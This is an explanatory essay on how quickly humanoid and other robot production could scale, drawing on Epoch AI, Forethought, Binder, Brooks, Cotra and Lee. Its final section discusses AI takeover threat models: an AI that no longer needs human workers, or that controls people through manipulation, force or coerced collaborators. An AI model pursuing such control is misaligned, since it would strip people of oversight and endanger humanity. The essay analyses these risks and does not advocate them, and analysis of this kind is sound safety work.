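The fastest growth rate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, an Epoch AI report by Denain and Rivière (2026), is the actual trend in humanoid production from 2022 to 2025. If that trend continued, there would be more humanoids than people by 2035, so it can't last. Denain and Rivière call it anomalous because it started from a few hundred robots and most buyers wanted them for research or marketing.

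The 38% comes from SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose total launches grew from 46 to 582 in eight years. Brooks considers this very fast for any complex technology. But rockets are hard to make, and companies have expanded production of simpler goods much faster.

Denain and Rivière estimate that billions of people do physical work. 51 million robots would equal only about 5% of even one billion workers. If each robot worked 20 hours a day at half a person's speed, it would do the work of 1.25 people on eight-hour shifts, which raises the share to about 6%. If the total doubles every year, it passes a billion in 2040. If it grows 38% a year, it gets there in 2053.

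Robots also wear out, but this matters little while production doubles every year, because about 97% of the humanoids built by the end of 2035 would be less than five years old at that point. If production grew by 38% a year instead, the share would be about 83%, and manufacturers would have to use more of their output to replace old robots.

Humanoids won't do all the work. Manufacturers also made about 570,000 robot arms in 2025, although at the recent pace that output takes eight years to double. Policy Gradients' *The Manufacturing of the Future Won’t Be Human-Shaped* describes humanoids as useful transition labour in factories laid out for people. New factories could rely more on other machines, which would make the number of humanoids an increasingly poor measure of how much work robots do.

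### Could factories build robots that fast?

Denain and Rivière asked what would happen if robots suddenly became useful for a huge range of jobs at the end of 2027, and looked at earlier surges in demand. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry, even with wartime urgency and government money.

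A robot maker could build a new factory in China in six to nine months if cost were not a constraint. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. In Western countries, a new factory usually takes two years or more, but a manufacturer can refit an existing car plant in six to ten months. Producing 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

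The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. One calculation assumes a humanoid that needs six planetary reducers and four of another type. Current world output of reducers would be enough for about 500,000 such robots a year if nobody else bought any. Robots with very dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers.

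Denain and Rivière consider it clearly achievable to produce 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year three years after the surge in demand, and plausible to produce 5 to 10 million. They think producing more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. The yearly-doubling path needs only 800,000 in 2030, so factories and parts probably won't hold it back before then, though a shortage of customers might. By 2035, the same path would need about 50 of those giant factories and, if the robots' design stayed the same, about 50 times today's output of planetary reducers.

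Even if production surged to 10 million robots in 2030 and then doubled every year, the total would pass a billion in 2036, only four years earlier than on the simple path. That is roughly the shortest timeline for forecasts that assume human-run factories. It could be shorter if robots did much of the building, a possibility that Denain and Rivière left out of their estimates.

Tesla's plans are far more ambitious than any of these paths. Its line in Fremont is meant to build a million Optimus robots a year, and a second one in Texas could eventually build 10 million. On the October 2026 earnings call, Elon Musk said that Fremont would need at least another year to reach 20,000 robots a week (胡, 2026, *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表*). If Fremont reached that rate at the start of 2028, it would make five times as many humanoids that year as the yearly-doubling path projects for the whole world. It would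 also need twice as many reducers as the world can supply today, so suppliers would have to expand quickly unless Tesla's design used fewer.

The call gave several reasons to doubt this schedule. 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, notes that Tesla published no output or order figures and that Musk told investors not to expect large sales in 2027. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, so the slowest supplier limits production, and the hands are still the hardest part to build. Tesla also plans to use 10,000 to 20,000 of the robots to practise tasks and produce training data, so these will count as production without replacing any workers.

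Higher production should lower prices. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd assumes that each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20%, as happened with solar energy. After ten doublings, a $100,000 humanoid would cost about $11,000. But estimates for other industries range from 5% to 40%, and at 5% the robot would still cost about $60,000.

### Separate projects or a shared model

If narrow robots come first, the pace of automation depends on how they are extended to new tasks. If every new task needs its own engineering project, automation advances only as fast as engineers can complete those projects. If all the robots share a model that improves with each job, narrow deployments provide income and data for developing more general robots, and automation speeds up.

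The difference becomes large over many tasks. Suppose the first task costs $200,000 to engineer. If every later one costs the same, 1,000 tasks cost $200 million. Now suppose that the cost of a new task falls by 20% each time the number of completed tasks doubles. The cost of task *n* is then

c(n) = $200,000 × n^(−0.32).

With a shared model, the thousandth task costs about $22,000 to automate, and all 1,000 together cost about $32 million. A company that spends $10 million a year on engineering would need a little over three years to automate them all this way, compared with 20 years using separate projects.

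In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, disagree about which of these is more likely. Cotra expects robotics to follow the history of software, with general-purpose robots taking over the harder physical tasks. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess with a special method for each, but broadly trained models later learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time.

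Lee expects specialised robots to remain cheaper and more efficient than general-purpose ones. A machine bolted to the floor does most of a job, and a person brings it parts or repairs it. Companies would expand production this way, automating 95% to 99% of the work and hiring people for the rest. If Lee is right, the narrow stage may last for decades.

Task-specific robots alone could still change manufacturing a great deal. AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* points out that some of the hardest tasks to automate, such as assembling unique parts into special machinery, come up rarely. A factory could cut its labour sharply by automating only the frequent tasks.

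The hours of robot data each new task needs would help to show which account is right. Generalist reports about one hour per task for GEN-1, and a steady fall in that figure as the company added tasks would support the shared-model account. But data is only part of what a new job requires, so it would be more informative to measure the total time and money it takes to get from a customer's order to a full shift at the required success rate. If that total fell as the developer completed more tasks, it would mean the tasks were benefiting from a shared model, whereas a constant total would mean each task was still a separate project.

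Even this figure could mislead, because companies automate the easiest jobs first. If each new job is harder than the last, the cost per task could stay flat even while the model improves. To avoid this, outsiders could choose a new set of equally difficult tasks each year and have developers automate them. No developer has published yearly results of this kind, and the data savings reported for GEN-1 and Helix 2.5 cover only tasks that their makers chose.

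### An industrial explosion

Some writers expect physical work to change very quickly once AI can do most cognitive work. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that its publisher calls rough, describes a feedback loop in which robot factories build more robot factories. Forethought expects this loop to start later than a similar one in software, and to run more slowly at first, because physical tasks are more varied and data about them is expensive. Building millions of robots also takes years, whereas a developer can copy a trained AI model millions of times at once.

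The note divides the process into three stages:

- AI-directed human labour: people do the physical work while AI systems watch through cameras and tell them what to do.
- Autonomous robot factories: robots and other machines replace the people and build more machines.
- Nanotechnology: very small machines build things faster than large ones can.

Forethought estimates that AI could raise physical output about tenfold just by directing human workers. It multiplies a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run companies and another doubling as office workers move into manual jobs. Each factor is uncertain. A fast worker's advantage may come from strength or years of practice, which AI can't supply by giving instructions through an earpiece, and a company may be more productive because it has better machines. A stage in which AI directs human workers is still plausible,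 because it needs no progress in robotics. It would also raise demand for manual workers just as AI displaced people from offices.

For the robot stage, Forethought estimates how long the machines would take to double in number. One method uses

doubling time = value of the physical capital / value it produces in a year.

American manufacturing produces nearly half the value of its physical capital each year, which implies a doubling time of about two years. Forethought shortens this to about one year because AI systems might run the factories much better. A second method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for its own construction. If a $100,000 robot works day and night and does $240,000 of work a year, it takes five months. Forethought lengthens that to between one and two years to allow for building new factories, then shortens it again to account for cheap AI labour. Forethought's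 note gives the doubling time as around a year in one place and a few years in another.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reaches a similar figure with a better method. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. In his model, he replaced the human workers with robots and computer chips, then calculated how fast all the industries could grow together. Because the tables include electricity, steel and machine tools, the calculation limits the number of robots to what the other industries could support.

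Binder found that such an economy could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included. Today's economy grows slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it makes, and new factories would be useless without people to staff them. If robots could staff them, owners would have a reason to reinvest much more. Output would double every 20 months even if they reinvested only half of it.

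The start would be slower because few autonomous robots exist and the machine tools for making them are also scarce. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double, and robot production reaches tens of millions within a few years. That growth in robot production is somewhat faster than Denain and Rivière consider plausible for humanoids, but Binder's robots include other kinds of machines.

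Some tasks might resist automation, but Binder thinks they would delay growth less than people expect. If a share *u* of the work still needs people, and everyone freed from the other tasks moves into it, output can grow by a factor of

1/u

before workers run out. With one task in 20, that is 20-fold. With one in five, it is only fivefold. The formula assumes that any worker can do the remaining tasks wherever they arise. Lee's examples suggest otherwise: if a mine in Chile needs someone for 1% of its work, that person has to be in Chile and know the job.

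Binder also assumes a robot price far below that of Digit today. He calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock could pay for itself in six weeks by replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour. A $200,000 Digit working at half a person's speed would take about a year and a half of nonstop work to pay for itself, not counting software and repairs.

These calculations show that the build-out could take years instead of generations once machines can do all the work, but not when machines will be able to do it. Binder assumes AGI from the start and writes that nobody knows whether it will arrive in 2030 or 2050. The starting date also depends on whether robots will be able to do things like thread a cable behind a panel, which the input-output tables can't show.

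### What self-driving cars suggest

In 1987, Brooks saw a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway. In 2012, he rode in a forerunner of Google's Waymo on a motorway in California. By the summer of 2026, Waymo was the clear leader in the United States, with permission to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars. Reaching this point with a machine that does only one task took 39 years from the talk and 14 from the ride.

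Waymo's cars also still need people. Brooks describes customer agents, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a broken traffic light, and gig workers who go out to close doors that passengers left open. When the power failed across much of San Francisco in December 2025, the cars came to more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. Some cars sent requests for staff to confirm what to do, the requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked intersections. A warehouse with a thousand robots could have the same problem if one unusual event meant they all needed help at once.

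Lee similarly says that ten years ago, Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. Six years ago, he wrote about Starship's pavement delivery robots, which seemed to work well and looked likely to appear everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but most places still don't have the robots. Lee suspects that repairs, human help and thin profit margins slowed their spread, since the technology needed no breakthrough.

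The comparison with self-driving cars is too pessimistic for many factory jobs. A car that makes a mistake at speed can kill someone, and it has to share the streets with the public. A robot that drops a tote behind a barrier wastes a minute of a worker's time, so a factory can accept a much higher failure rate. But carmakers already knew how to build cars by the million, and every car on the road could record data while people drove it. Musk told investors that Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, has no such fleet.

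Deployment can also grow fast while it is still small. Waymo served five major American cities in 2025 and planned to double that number in 2026. Brooks is almost certainly right that it can't reach 50 in 2027, but if the number kept doubling every year, it would pass 50 in 2029.

Brooks has published dated predictions since 2018 and reviews them every year, so his record deserves some weight. He says readers thought the original list was very pessimistic, but that it proved slightly too optimistic overall. Many of the predictions are only that something will happen no earlier than a certain year, so they count as correct however late it happens. The record is good evidence that companies promise too much, but weaker evidence that Brooks's own dates are right.

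Brooks predicts that the dexterity of humanoids in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He also expects walking humanoids to stay too dangerous to have near people unless someone invents new mechanical systems. His doubts about sales forecasts are well founded. One chief executive predicted humanoids in 10% of American homes by 2030, or roughly 13 million, but doubling production every year would yield only about 1.6 million worldwide by then. Brooks's January 2026 claim that humanoids had shown no practical work was too strong, however, because Digit had already done such work at GXO, as had Figure's robots at BMW.

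People have also underestimated how fast technology would improve, especially software. Binder criticises a widely cited economic forecast for assuming, in effect, that AI would stay at its 2023 level for ten years. By 2026, AI was already well beyond that level. People have made similar errors about robotics, such as Goldberg's pessimism about training robots on video of people.

Sceptics have often been too late in predicting when a machine would first do something, while enthusiasts have often been too early in predicting when it would be widely used. It is therefore sensible to expect impressive robot demonstrations sooner than most experts do, but to allow plenty of time between those demonstrations and the point when a million robots are in use. The time needed to raise reliability from 99% to 99.99% is the hardest part to estimate, because it depends on both software and experience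 in the field.

### Can better software AI shorten the lag?

AI systems have solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, and researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. A computer can check a proof quickly, but there is no equally quick way to check whether a robot's gripper will hold a wet glass.

AI could still speed up the robotics work that engineers do at a computer. Suppose a new robot hand takes 12 months to develop, seven for design and programming and five for physical trials. If AI made the computer work ten times as fast, development would take 5.7 months, nearly all of it spent on physical trials. Even if the computer work took no time, development would still take five months.

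Some trials are easy to speed up with more robots. At 40 seconds each, 30,000 grasping trials would keep one robot busy for two weeks, but 100 robots could finish them in under four hours. More robots don't shorten a wear test. A finger joint needs about 14 months to complete 10,000 hours of nonstop use, even if 100 joints are tested at once. Engineers can speed up wear by raising the load or the temperature, but then they have to show that the joint fails in the same way as it would in normal use.

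Musk named AI capability, mechanical reliability and working life as Optimus's remaining problems. Better software AI should help most with AI capability. Improving reliability and working life will take months of running robots until they break. Manufacturers can do some of this testing while they build factories, so it may delay automation by less than the full testing time.

Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware, as she believes self-driving cars were. If so, progress in AI software could make existing robots useful fairly suddenly, and the lag would shrink to the time needed to build more of them. Lee thinks the hardware is also inadequate. He points to hands, energy use and repair costs, and says a prototype might run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. Such a robot would not be worth buying even if its AI model were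 perfect.

### When could AI do without human labour?

Cotra and Lee's main disagreement is about a much later milestone, which Cotra calls self-sufficient AI. She means a population of AI systems that, with the chips, power plants, mines, factories and robots supporting it, could keep growing even if every human suddenly died. It would have to repair its own power supply and replace worn-out chips, and eventually mine quartz and build new chip factories.

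Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, and possible within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. Once a humanoid with all the necessary human abilities exists, he expects another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million to a billion cheap, easily repaired ones. Yearly doubling from 50,000 would reach 100 million in about 11 years, which is within Lee's range, but his range starts only once that first humanoid has been built.

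Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee argues that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production, because thousands of workers know which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a capable system could rediscover much of the rest by trial and error. She also thinks AI might bypass humanoids by inventing tiny self-replicating machines, possibly based on biology. Lee doubts that AI could invent them quickly.

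The speed of automation matters for AI risk because an AI system that depends on human workers would destroy itself by killing everyone. In her newsletter, Cotra therefore treats self-sufficiency as a requirement for the kind of takeover in which AI wipes out humanity. She guesses that AI depends on tens of millions of people today. As long as it does, those people have some power over it, because they could refuse to do work such as repairing power lines.

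This protection is incomplete, because an AI system might take control through manipulation or force while people continued to do the physical work. Lee accepts that AI could in theory run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them, but doubts that people would put up with it. His scenario resembles Forethought's stage of AI-directed human labour, which needs no advanced robots.

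The number of people AI still needs may therefore matter more than the date when it no longer needs any. An AI system that turned against humanity would have to control a large population if it still needed a million people, but if it needed only a few hundred, Cotra argues, a small group of coerced people or willing collaborators would be enough. Lee doubts that the number could fall to thousands before robots can do nearly everything, because the remaining jobs are spread across mines, forests, telephone poles and crawl spaces all over the world.

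Binder describes a similar danger from governments. States have always needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives people some influence over their rulers. A government with an automated economy and army could ignore its citizens, even if the AI did exactly as it was told.

Cotra and Lee would both watch the number of humanoids and the quality of their hands, and Lee puts particular weight on cost and repairs. If robotics advanced quickly but companies built few humanoids, Lee would take that as a sign that people still had an essential role. Cotra would rather have a map of everything that goes into making and powering AI chips, showing which steps people do and which machines do. Specialised robots could greatly reduce the share of steps that people do, one step at a time, without a general-purpose robot ever going on sale.
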